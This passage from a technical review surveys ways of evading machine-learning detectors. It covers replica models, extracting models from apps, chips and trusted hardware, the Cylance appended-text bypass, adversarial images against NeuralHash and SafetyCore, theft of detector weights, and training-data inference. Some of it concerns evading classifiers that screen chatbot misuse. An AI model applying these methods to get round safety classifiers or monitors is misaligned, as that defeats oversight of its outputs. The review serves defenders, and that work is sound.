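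Architecture affected evasion more than it affected agreement between the replica and the original. Using a replica with a different architecture lowered the success of finished files by about 15 percentage points, nearly as much as using different features. Hiding the architecture could therefore reduce evasion even if it hardly affects how well an attacker can predict ordinary verdicts. But the 15-point drop is an average over many mismatched pairs, and an attacker could do better by picking a replica whose evasions transfer well to most designs.

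Evasions found on a replica can fail when the target uses different features, because the target may not measure the properties that the evader changes. McFadden and colleagues saw the largest losses in transfer when either the replica or the target used the smallest feature set, which had 379 features while the others had at least 10,000.

A one-year gap in training data had no measurable effect. This weakens the argument that an evader needs a fresh replica, but the test left out any malware that the detectors had failed to recognize, so it provides little evidence about new malware that an old public model would miss.

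A few queries to the target can make up for much of the mismatch. On average, the learned strategy did better than the finished files within three queries, because it could try something else when the target flagged a file. Rigaki had earlier combined copying and evasion in one algorithm, MEME. When McFadden and colleagues adapted MEME and four similar designs to Android, their own program's evasion rate was at least 5.6 percentage points higher than that of any of the five.

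If the detector runs on the vendor's server, the evader gives up some secrecy for the extra success, since the vendor receives every failed version of the malware.

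## Taking the model out of a product or reading it from hardware

If the detector runs on the evader's computer or phone instead, the vendor sees none of the failed attempts. The evader may not need a replica either, because the product contains the original. Vendors ship detectors this way because the device can check a file or photograph without an internet connection, the answer comes faster, and private data stays on the device.

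A product that works offline has to contain everything that determines its verdict: the feature extraction, architecture, parameters and threshold. The processor must read all of these to compute a score, and the customer controls the processor. The vendor can make the parts harder to find but can't leave any of them out. An evader can get a copy by buying or downloading the product like any other customer.

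According to *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), developers typically package a single trained model into an app and give every user the same file. One copy is therefore usually enough for an evader, who can test malware directly against that model instead of hoping that evasions built on a substitute will transfer to it. Another part of the product may still catch the malware.

### How often researchers could copy models from apps

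*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of those, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked one of these apps could copy its model.

For the protected apps, Sun and colleagues tried to capture the model from the phone's memory while the app ran. They selected 82 apps but could get only 29 to start their machine-learning functions, partly because some required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29. The study reports this as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%. Many apps license the same models from the same suppliers, so those 18 extractions affected 347 apps. The sample was small and the researchers favoured apps with widely used models, so the percentage is only a rough guide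 to protected apps in general.

One of the 18 apps was a malware detector. It used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and more than a thousand features, such as the permissions that an app requests. Its developer had encrypted the feature information but not the model, apparently expecting the model to be useless without that information. Hiding the features was sensible, given how much the feature list helped the attack on PDFrate. But the app had to decrypt the feature information to use it, and the researchers recovered it by intercepting the decryption.

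*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later studies that were larger or more automated. In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024), Nayan, Guo and colleagues examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Unpacking the apps yielded about 49% of all the models and 34% of the unique ones. A tool called DeMistify extracts a model together with the code needed to run it, and could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps (83%). This is especially useful to an evader, who needs both the model and its feature extraction to work.

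Encryption stops some of these tools. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried Sun and colleagues' memory-capture method on several apps with encrypted models. It failed on nearly half, because some apps used unfamiliar decryption routines and some captured models lacked the description of their inputs and outputs. Nayan and colleagues also found that advanced extraction techniques often failed outside the laboratory. However, these results are for general tools used across many apps, while an evader needs to succeed with only one product and can spend weeks on it.

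Some developers compile the model into machine code, so the product contains no separate model file. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reverses this process. It uses a language model to recognise which mathematical operation each piece of code performs, then runs the program and reads the weights from memory. It turned 88 compiled programs back into nearly identical models. For eight others, whose compilers had rounded the weights to save space, the rebuilt models averaged only 72% accuracy.

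### The Cylance antivirus product

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the security company's researchers studied an installed copy of Cylance's antivirus product and found a way to disguise almost any malware. The product used a neural network to score programs from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (harmless). The researchers found these scores by turning on the product's detailed logging.

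The product contained the network in an encrypted file, along with the key. Skylight's researchers didn't need the key at first. They wrote a small program that loaded Cylance's own scoring component and gave it the encrypted file. They could then score as many programs as they liked and watch how the component arrived at each score.

The component computed 7,000 features, many based on pieces of text inside the program. It also had a list of exceptions that could override the network's score for a few dozen families of programs, including a popular online game. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added the exception for the game after false alarms and had later retrained the network to treat the game as harmless. If so, the network might have learned to associate text from the game with harmless programs. The researchers bought the game, copied the text from its main program and added it to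 the end of a well-known hacking tool. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

The same text worked on other malware without changing how it ran. When Skylight added it several times to each of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed. CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a success rate of about 85% and reports that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The notice doesn't explain the difference, but the Center judged that an attacker would need little effort in either case.

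Cylance released a patch on July 21, 2019, three days after Skylight published its findings. The company said it had added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In September, Skylight reported that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance told Skylight it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight couldn't verify this.

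CERT expected the patch to stop the particular text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but not to be a lasting solution. Its analysts wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and that Skylight's method would probably work on other products that rely on machine learning. They based this on experience with image recognition and similar systems, and said they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder. They advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

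Because Skylight had the model, it could find a flaw that general knowledge of antivirus software would not have suggested. The flaw was probably unusually severe, though, since Kaspersky's researchers found no single addition that worked nearly as well on the network they tested.

### Image detectors from Apple and Google

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The check relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a short code called a hash. Resized or slightly edited copies of a picture should get the same hash, so the phone could compare each photograph's hash with those of known abuse images.

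Within two weeks, and before Apple launched the system, a developer found NeuralHash in iPhone software already in use and published instructions for rebuilding it as an ordinary model file. Other people soon used the copy to make pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. This meant someone might be able to send a victim innocent-looking pictures that the phone would report.

Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one and that a match on the phone would not be enough to report anyone. In a review of possible attacks on the system, the company said it could examine an account's matching pictures only after there were about 30. Its servers would then compare those pictures with the known abuse images using a second, independent hash, which Apple kept private, and a person would review any that still matched. An attacker with NeuralHash could make a harmless picture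 match on the phone, but couldn't test whether it would also match on the server.

This addressed the worry about false accusations but did little about evasion. The server would have checked only pictures that NeuralHash had already matched, so it would never have examined an abuse image altered to change its hash. Nobody could test the private check in practice, because Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

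Four years after the NeuralHash extraction, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied a detector that was already in service, as they describe in *Breaking SafetyCore*. SafetyCore is part of Android, and Google's messaging app uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity. The researchers, who work for Skyld AI, found the model unencrypted among SafetyCore's files.

The file stored each parameter as a whole number between fixed limits, a way of saving space known as quantization. This prevents an attacker from following the model's gradient directly. But the file also has to contain a scale s and an offset z, which turn a stored number q back into an approximate parameter w:

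w ≈ s × (q − z)

Suppose s is 0.02 and z is 10. A parameter of 0.507 becomes 0.507 / 0.02 + 10 = 35.35, which the file stores as 35. The formula turns this back into 0.02 × (35 − 10) = 0.50. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt the whole model this way and noticed no significant difference in its behaviour.

They then used the rebuilt model's gradient to slightly alter harmless pictures, and the messaging app blurred all three that they show. The same method can keep the app from blurring an explicit picture, though they chose not to illustrate this. Three pictures are too few to establish a success rate, but every Android device uses the same model, so a picture that fools one device should fool the rest until Google updates the model.

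### Encrypting or disguising the model

Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review covers 44 papers that propose defences for models on customers' devices and 17 that present attacks. About half of the defences are meant to prevent theft. None is designed to make the model harder to fool, although about a third of the attack papers are about fooling it. If someone does get the model out, these defences therefore don't make the detector any harder to evade.

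An encrypted file protects the model until the product uses it. To compute a score, the product must decrypt the parameters into memory, where someone with full control of the device can copy them. Guyomard and colleagues note that most of the software libraries that run models are open source, so an attacker can usually work out which function loads the model and intercept it there. Downloading the model for each use instead of storing it has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues captured most of the models they obtained just before the app released the memory.

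Other schemes tie the model to its app. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe one called MMGuard in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026). MMGuard alters a model so that it gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about half a second to their start-up time. The check runs on the customer's phone, so an attacker can study and remove it. An evader can also leave the model inside its app and query it there, much as Skylight used Cylance's own scoring component.

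Obfuscation disguises the model instead of locking it. A developer might rename its parts, add layers that do nothing, scramble the parameters or spread them through the app's code. Huang and colleagues report that with one tool, DynaMO, an attacker could extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%, but the app used 28% more memory. DynaMO's developers built it after finding that an attacker could defeat their previous tool by observing the model as it ran.

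Huang and colleagues explain that a disguised model still has to compute the same function as the original. At some point, the hidden pieces must combine to give the right answer, and an attacker can watch this happen. An evader may not need to undo the disguise, because search programs such as GAMMA use only a model's answers.

Hiding a model's parameters still has some value until an attacker extracts them. A review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues describes a tool called REOM, which converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form whose gradient an attacker can use. Attacks that used the gradient succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that had no access to the model's internals. Hiding the parameters might hold attackers to the lower rate, but they have better methods without the gradient than the ones in that comparison. In another experiment in the review, researchers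 trained replicas on answers collected from ten real apps and used them to fool the original models 67% of the time on average.

Watermarks are less useful here. *THEMIS* adds a hidden pattern of behaviour to a finished model, which lets the owner prove that a rival's app contains a stolen copy. An evader keeps the copy private, so the owner cannot check it for the pattern.

### Splitting the model

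A vendor can put only part of the detector on the device and keep the rest on a server. The attacker then can't copy the part on the server, and the vendor can count queries again. However, the detector needs a network connection, and some information about each input leaves the device.

How much protection this gives depends on where the vendor makes the split. The Kaspersky exercise showed that keeping only the model on the server doesn't stop an attacker from using replicas to find evasions. If the device instead runs the early layers of a network, the attacker can keep those layers unchanged and train replacements for the missing ones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list this as a known attack on split models.

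The split may also protect the user's privacy less than it seems to. The same review describes an attack that reconstructed recognisable pictures from a network's output after as many as 42 layers, so sending an early layer's output instead of a photograph may still reveal what the photograph shows.

To avoid the network connection, many researchers split the model within the device. They put a small part in a trusted execution environment and run the rest on the graphics processor (GPU), which is fast but open to the device's owner. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues) describes the aim as letting an attacker who would otherwise have full access see only the model's answers. Researchers don't protect the whole model because doing so is slow. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that running a language model entirely inside a trusted execution environment took 112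 times as long as running it without protection.

The part of the model on the GPU needs to be disguised because it contains most of the parameters. A common method scrambles the parameters before they leave the protected area and corrects the results when they return. But many private models are adapted from public ones, and the adaptation changes most parameters only slightly. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this similarity to recover the private parameters.

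As a simplified example, suppose a public model contains the lists of weights (2, −1) and (1, 2). The vendor trains it further, and the first list becomes (2.1, −1.1). To hide this list, the vendor multiplies it by a secret factor of 3 and moves it to a random position, so the attacker sees (6.3, −3.3). The cosine between this list and (2, −1) is 0.9998, compared with −0.02 for (1, 2), so the attacker can tell that it came from (2, −1). Assuming that training barely changed the list's overall size, the attacker estimates the factor as 3.18 and gets (1.98, −1.04), which is close to the private values. *MirageNet* (2026) describes the same weakness and notes that when a vendor scrambles only some of the weights, the scrambled ones stand out from the rest.

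A vendor who adapts a detector from a public model therefore gives the attacker a reference for undoing the disguise and a good starting point for a replica. Newer schemes try to remove the resemblance. Wang and colleagues proposed randomizing the direction of each list of weights, but reversing the randomization inside the protected area took about 41% of the running time. LoRO adds a random-looking mask to every parameter and takes on average 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference. *Amulet* (2025) includes a mathematical proof that its scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals, and takes up to 4.8 times as long.

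Such a proof covers only the scrambled weights, so an attacker may find a flaw elsewhere in the scheme. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in protections that hide values with random noise prepared in advance. Xiong and colleagues also broke several existing methods before proposing their own. Vendors would be unwise to rely on a new scheme until other researchers have tried to break it.

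### Putting the whole detector in a trusted execution environment

If the protected area is large and fast enough, the vendor doesn't have to split the model. The 112-fold slowdown is no longer typical of the best designs. Huang and colleagues describe TZ-LLM, which runs a whole language model in the protected area of a phone's processor and gives that area access to the phone's AI accelerator. Users wait 5% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer, and later words take 1% to 5% longer.

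Availability is now a bigger obstacle than speed to running models in a protected area. Phones differ in their processors, accelerators and model formats, and Huang and colleagues found no widely adopted way for ordinary app developers to do it. A phone maker could protect its own detector more easily than an independent antivirus company could.

Servers are further ahead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs. The hardware encrypts the model's weights in the processor's memory and on the links between chips, and isolates them inside the GPU. The server's operating system never has the keys. Before anyone sends it secrets, the server must pass attestation, in which the chips provide signed evidence that they are genuine and are running the expected software. A vendor could install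 a detector in a customer's data centre and send the decryption key only after the server passes attestation.

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that use physical access to get around such protection. They insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory:

- WireTap, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites, broke the server version of Intel's SGX this way.
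- Battering RAM uses a cheap interposer for DDR4 memory to make two addresses lead to the same place, and escapes the check for this that runs when the machine starts. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists it among the known attacks.
- TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), it watches how the encrypted data changes and can extract the key that Intel's TDX uses to certify a machine.

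An attacker with a certification key may be able to fake attestation. The vendor would then send the model to a machine that looks protected but lets its owner read everything. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also presents its own software-only attack, which extracts a similar root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

These attacks matter most when the customer is the suspected attacker. A cloud company can lock its server rooms and watch who enters, but a customer who owns the server can take their time opening it. Few evaders are likely to go to this trouble for an ordinary antivirus product, but it would take only one well-equipped attacker to extract a model and share it.

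Even a perfect trusted execution environment would have to return verdicts, and the device's owner could use them to train a replica in private. The environment could limit the number of queries, but an antivirus program must be able to scan a disk with hundreds of thousands of files, so the limit couldn't be strict.

### Reading the model from timing, power and emissions

A side channel can leak information about a model even when the attacker can't read the memory that holds it. Different calculations take different amounts of time and power, and changing currents in a chip give off radio waves. An attacker who measures these can infer the calculation. For most shipped detectors, copying the model from memory is easier. Side channels become more attractive when the model is inside a trusted execution environment or a sealed chip.

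The architecture is the easiest part to recover. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), each type of layer leaves a recognisable pattern in a recording of power or emissions. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, produces a repeating pattern, while a ReLU layer produces sharp spikes. The attacker can count the layers from the repetitions and estimate their sizes from how long each one takes. Recovering the architecture this way is harder on hardware that does many calculations at once.

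To recover parameters, the attacker has to measure much finer differences. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by an input that the attacker knows, and uses more power when the result has more ones in binary. The attacker tries two guesses for the weight:

| Guess | Result for input 3 | Result for input 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001, two ones | 15 = 1111, four ones |
| 5 | 15 = 1111, four ones | 25 = 11001, three ones |

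If the chip draws more power for input 5 than for input 3, the weight is more likely to be 3. Measurements are noisy, so the attacker repeats this with many inputs and keeps the weight whose predicted power draw correlates best with the recordings. This method, called correlation power analysis, also works with electromagnetic emissions.

The next table summarises what researchers have recovered from several kinds of signal and the access they needed.

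| Signal | What it revealed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power or emissions of an accelerator | Layer types, with estimates of their number and size | A probe on or near the chip |
| Timing of a processor's cache | Architecture and the size of input images | A program running on the same device |
| Timing of operations on a phone's GPU | Architecture, with 97% to 100% accuracy | The ability to profile the model as it runs |
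| Power or emissions for known inputs | Parameters, mostly on simple chips | A probe, and many runs with known inputs |

The cache and GPU results come from Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review. The cache attack made copying a model up to 5.8 times as effective as copying it without knowing anything about it, and the most useful detail it revealed was the size of the input images. That fits the earlier evidence that knowing the architecture helps little in training a replica. The GPU attack still reached 97% when the developer had disguised the names of the operations, because the disguise didn't change how long each one took.

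Parameters have been much harder to read from fast hardware than from small chips. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier attacks that recovered whole networks from microcontrollers, the simple processors in household devices. Another team used emissions from a highly parallel accelerator to find the network's architecture, but could extract weights only from the first two layers, and only for filters with a single input and output channel. When many multiplications happen at once, their signals add up, so the attacker can't easily tell which part came from which weight.

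Attackers can combine a side channel with queries. The same paper describes an attack on a chip running a network whose weights can take only two values. The researchers read the architecture from the chip's emissions, then estimated the parameters by active learning, much as an attacker would train a replica. They needed the network's full scores, so a detector that returned only verdicts would have stopped this version of the attack.

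Researchers disagree about how effective these methods will be. *Kraken* (2026) presents electromagnetic attacks on neural networks from close to the hardware and from farther away, and the longer-range attacks would remove the need to touch the device. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* tested common attacks on a modern commercial accelerator and found practical limits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than earlier work suggests. If a large detector runs on a modern accelerator, a capable attacker with access to the hardware is likely to learn its architecture but less likely to extract all its parameters this way.

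## Securing the stored parameters, code and training data

An evader who can't extract a detector from a product or chip can try to steal it from its developer. The developer's systems hold the parameters, the threshold and the feature-extraction code, and often the training data. A thief who breaks into these systems can copy the detector exactly without querying it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal the parameters of a leading AI model. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. Few of the methods depend on what the stolen file contains, so a company that makes malware or fraud detectors faces most of the same threats.

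### How thieves reach the files

Intruders often exploit a flaw that the victim could have fixed. They broke into LastPass, the password manager company, through media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch for the flaw came out. RAND also cites the hacking group Lapsus$, which took source code from Microsoft in 2022. A detector's source code would help someone evade the detector because it contains the feature list.

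An intruder's chance of success depends heavily on their resources. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) estimates that if a company has only basic protections, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in its machine-learning software, while the most capable state hackers would have more than 80%. These figures are rounded expert opinions.

Insiders already have access to the stored files. Someone recruiting an employee to steal a file doesn't have to reveal who wants it or why, and can invent a purpose the employee would support, such as checking a fraud detector for bias.

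Badly configured storage makes theft even easier. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. It also lists forgotten, less secure copies as a separate route to theft. Such copies are a particular risk for detectors, because engineers can easily leave a small file in a code repository, in a backup or on a test machine.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* warns that the third-party libraries and pretrained models in AI systems may contain hidden flaws or malicious code. In December 2022, attackers compromised a package used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

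TechTarget's *AI model theft* cites a 2024 survey of 150 IT professionals in which 97% said their organisations were prioritising AI security, but only 20% were planning and testing for model theft. The survey came from HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND divides attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level for stopping each group. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

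| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted software for using the weights |
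| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage completely cut off from outside networks |

The levels are based on published evidence and interviews with more than 30 experts, not on tests of protected systems. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

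SL3 is a sensible target for many detector owners, because criminals have the most obvious reason to evade malware and fraud detectors, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders. But it would be expensive for a small company, because RAND's version calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides SL3 into 262 controls, which RAND expects organisations to be able to introduce in six to 12 months. Both this guide and MITRE's adapt a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, so a company that already follows the catalogue would have less work to do.

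AI companies have adopted some of these measures for their main models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve these protections. It also recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but it does not commit Anthropic to doing so unilaterally.

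In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify it. However, Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

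### Why limits on outgoing data don't protect small files

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Sending a large model over a slow connection takes a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it. RAND gives the example of a server that lets researchers run their own code on the weights but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour.

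The same limit would give a small detector almost no protection. For example, a linear detector might look for misuse of a language model by reading 8,192 of the values the model computes internally and multiplying each by a weight. At two bytes per weight, its parameters take up about 16 kilobytes. The table compares it with larger models.

| Model | Approximate size | Time to send at 400 KB an hour |
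|---|---|---|
| Language model with a trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 285 years |
| Detector built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, two bytes each | 16 GB | 4.6 years |
| ResNet-34 image classifier, four bytes per parameter | 84 MB | 9 days |
| EMBER2024 malware classifier, stored compactly | Under 1 MB | Under 2.5 hours |
| Linear detector with 8,192 weights, two bytes each | 16 KB | 2.5 minutes |

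Thieves may compress a model or take only part of it, so RAND advises companies to assume that its effective size is at least ten times smaller than it looks. The trillion-parameter model would still take 28 years to steal, but the linear detector would fill only about a dozen printed pages.

Lowering the limit to suit the smaller file wouldn't work either. At SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving protected storage each year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. That is 50 gigabytes a year for the large model but 819 bytes for the linear detector, enough for 18 yes-or-no verdicts a day. RAND warns that rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous to lose.

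A stolen linear detector of this kind is useful for offline evasion only if the thief can also compute the 8,192 values it takes as input. If those values come from a private language model, the thief needs that model too, and limits on outgoing data still help protect it. If the company built its service on a public model, the thief can download that model.

RAND's later work on protecting the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems fits detectors better. This knowledge can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on who knows what, and on leaks too small to show up as unusual traffic. A detector's parameters are nearly as easy to carry, but they are much easier to contain than knowledge in people's heads because the owner can keep them on a few servers.

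### Controls that work for small files

The most useful control is to let very few people read the parameter file. For large models at SL3, RAND suggests that at most 50 people should have direct access on an isolated network and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of its experts wanted total access cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A low limit is easier to justify for a small detector, because anyone who can open the file can take all of it at once. If two people must approve each access, a thief has to recruit or deceive both.

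The owner can also encrypt the file and keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Someone who finds an old backup then gets only the encrypted version. As with encrypted models in apps, an intruder on the server that runs the detector may still be able to copy the decrypted model from memory, unless the server uses a trusted execution environment.

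RAND would eventually like to keep the weights themselves in such a device, which would run the model but never release them, though it says that devices of this kind for large models still need to be developed. A small detector, which a limit on outgoing data can't protect, should be easier to protect this way, since the linear one needs only 16 kilobytes of storage and 8,192 multiplications per verdict.

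Most employees need only the detector's answers, so the owner can give them a service that runs the model instead of access to its parameters. RAND warns that such services need careful design, because a harmless-looking function that returns one weight at a time will return all of them if someone calls it often enough. Exact scores are also a risk, because an employee who knew the internal values for 8,193 suitable inputs could use the linear detector's scores to solve for its weights and offset, as an outsider can with logistic regression.

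Keeping the threshold in a separate system run by different people takes little effort but gives only modest protection. A thief who has the model and knows that its owner tolerates one false alarm per thousand harmless files can estimate the threshold by scoring 10,000 harmless files of their own and choosing a value near the tenth-highest score. This estimate will be off if the owner's customers have different kinds of files, but the thief can allow for that by aiming for a score well below the estimate.

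Separating the parameters from the feature-extraction code is probably more useful. A decision tree's test on feature 1,417 means little to someone who doesn't know what that feature measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets between teams in this way, so that no single insider can collect the full set. However, engineers can't easily investigate a wrong verdict without seeing both parts.

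Logs should record every time someone opens the file, however little data is moved. RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit. It also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to use, so that any access sets off an alarm. Many experts doubt that such traps work. With a 16-kilobyte file, an alarm will usually come too late to stop the theft, but the owner can still replace the detector.

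### How training data gets out

Training data helps someone copy a detector more than the architecture does, so the owner has good reason to guard the training set separately. This is often harder than guarding the parameters. RAND left training data out of its security levels partly because AI companies often collect it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others.

Developers reveal some of their training data when they publish a dataset or describe their sources in a paper. Anti-malware companies also exchange samples through services such as VirusTotal and through private feeds. Sharing helps each company recognize new malware sooner, but it also gives everyone on the feed the same files. A company can still keep its labels and its choice of training files private.

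Labelling contractors see the examples and usually the instructions for judging them. For a detector of chatbot misuse, those instructions explain how the company separates acceptable from unacceptable requests. An evader could use them to label examples for a replica. A company can limit the damage by giving each contractor only a small part of the data and none of the results.

Some detectors learn from synthetic examples. Anthropic, for instance, uses synthetic prompts and answers to train the classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The instructions for generating such examples may be worth as much to a thief as the examples themselves, because someone with a capable language model could use the instructions to produce similar data. The instructions are also likely to be far smaller.

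### What the model reveals about its training data

An attacker may learn something about the training data from the detector alone. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the developer trained the detector on it. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so in the simplest attack, the attacker measures the detector's loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below some cut-off.

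Suppose 60% of training files but only 40% of other files fall below the cut-off. If half of the attacker's files were in the training set, 60% of the files below the cut-off would be training files. But if only 1% were, the attack would pick out 60 training files and 3,960 others from 10,000 files, so only about 1.5% of the files it picked would be training files.

A malware author might use membership inference to find out whether a vendor has already collected a new piece of malware. The result would be hard to interpret, because the detector may also be confident about a file it has never seen that resembles known malware. Wang and Luan report that an attacker who slips files into the training data can make membership inference considerably easier, which is a realistic concern for vendors that train on files submitted by the public.

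In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data. The attacker can start with an arbitrary input and keep changing it to raise the model's score for a chosen label. With a face recognition system, where each label is one person, the result may resemble that person's face. An attacker who knows most of a customer's record and how a fraud detector scored it can also try each possible value for the missing entry and see which fits best.

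The first version recovers much less from a detector with only two labels, because "malicious" covers thousands of unrelated files. If both features of the earlier linear detector, with weights 2 and −1, must lie between 0 and 1, the input with the highest score is (1, 0), whether or not the training data contained anything like it. The attacker learns which feature values produce a high score, which helps with evasion, but doesn't recover a training file.

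Neither attack gives an evader anything close to the whole training set, so someone who wants the data would get much more of it by stealing the database. The attacks are more serious for detectors trained on personal records, because revealing even one customer's details can do harm.

### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

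P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every S. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a file was in the training set. After studying the model, they can be at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 99.97% if it is 8. A company can therefore claim differential privacy with a guarantee that means little in practice.

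The protection comes from adding random noise during training. For a neural network, the developer usually limits how far each example can move the parameters and then adds noise to each update. A decision tree shows how noise can reduce accuracy. Suppose a leaf contains n training files, all malicious, and its score is the share of malicious files. To make the count private, the developer adds Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε. If the detector flags only files that score at least 0.95, the noise may push the leaf's score below that threshold, and the detector will then miss every malicious file that lands there.

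| Files in the leaf | Chance of falling below 0.95 if ε = 1 | If ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.3% |

The noise hardly affects common malware but can hide a rare family completely. Overall accuracy might fall only slightly while the detector gets much worse at recognizing the new or unusual malware that an evader would prefer to use. A model with 500 trees uses every file 500 times, so by the simplest accounting each tree needs 500 times as much noise for the same total guarantee. More careful accounting reduces that amount, and some of the noise cancels out when the model adds up the trees' outputs.

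Differential privacy also protects less of what a malware vendor wants to hide. The guarantee covers one record at a time, and it weakens from ε to 50ε for a group of 50 related records. If ε is 0.1, an attacker who starts at even odds could become at most 52% sure that the vendor had trained on a particular file, but up to 99% sure that it had trained on a family of 50 variants. Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from training a replica, because the replica learns the general patterns that the noise is supposed to preserve. It makes more sense for a bank's fraud detector, where the secret is an individual customer's record.

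### Why public benchmark data weakens the secret

If a developer trains on a public benchmark such as EMBER2024, an attacker can obtain the same training data. The attacker can also check whether the developer used it. Benchmarks usually come with separate training and test files, and a lower average loss on the training files suggests that the detector was trained on them. Membership inference may be unreliable for a single file, but if 60% of 1,000 training files fall below a chosen loss cut-off and only 40% of 1,000 test files do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference in the age or type of files between the two sets could mislead the attacker, so the comparison is most reliable when the benchmark was split at random.

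Keeping the files private doesn't help much if the labels come from a public source. Anyone with enough access to VirusTotal can apply EMBER2024's public labelling rule to their own collection. Two companies that label different files this way teach their detectors to imitate the same group of antivirus products. This may be one reason why evasions found on public classifiers worked about as well as those found on replicas against the antivirus products Rigaki and Garcia tested.

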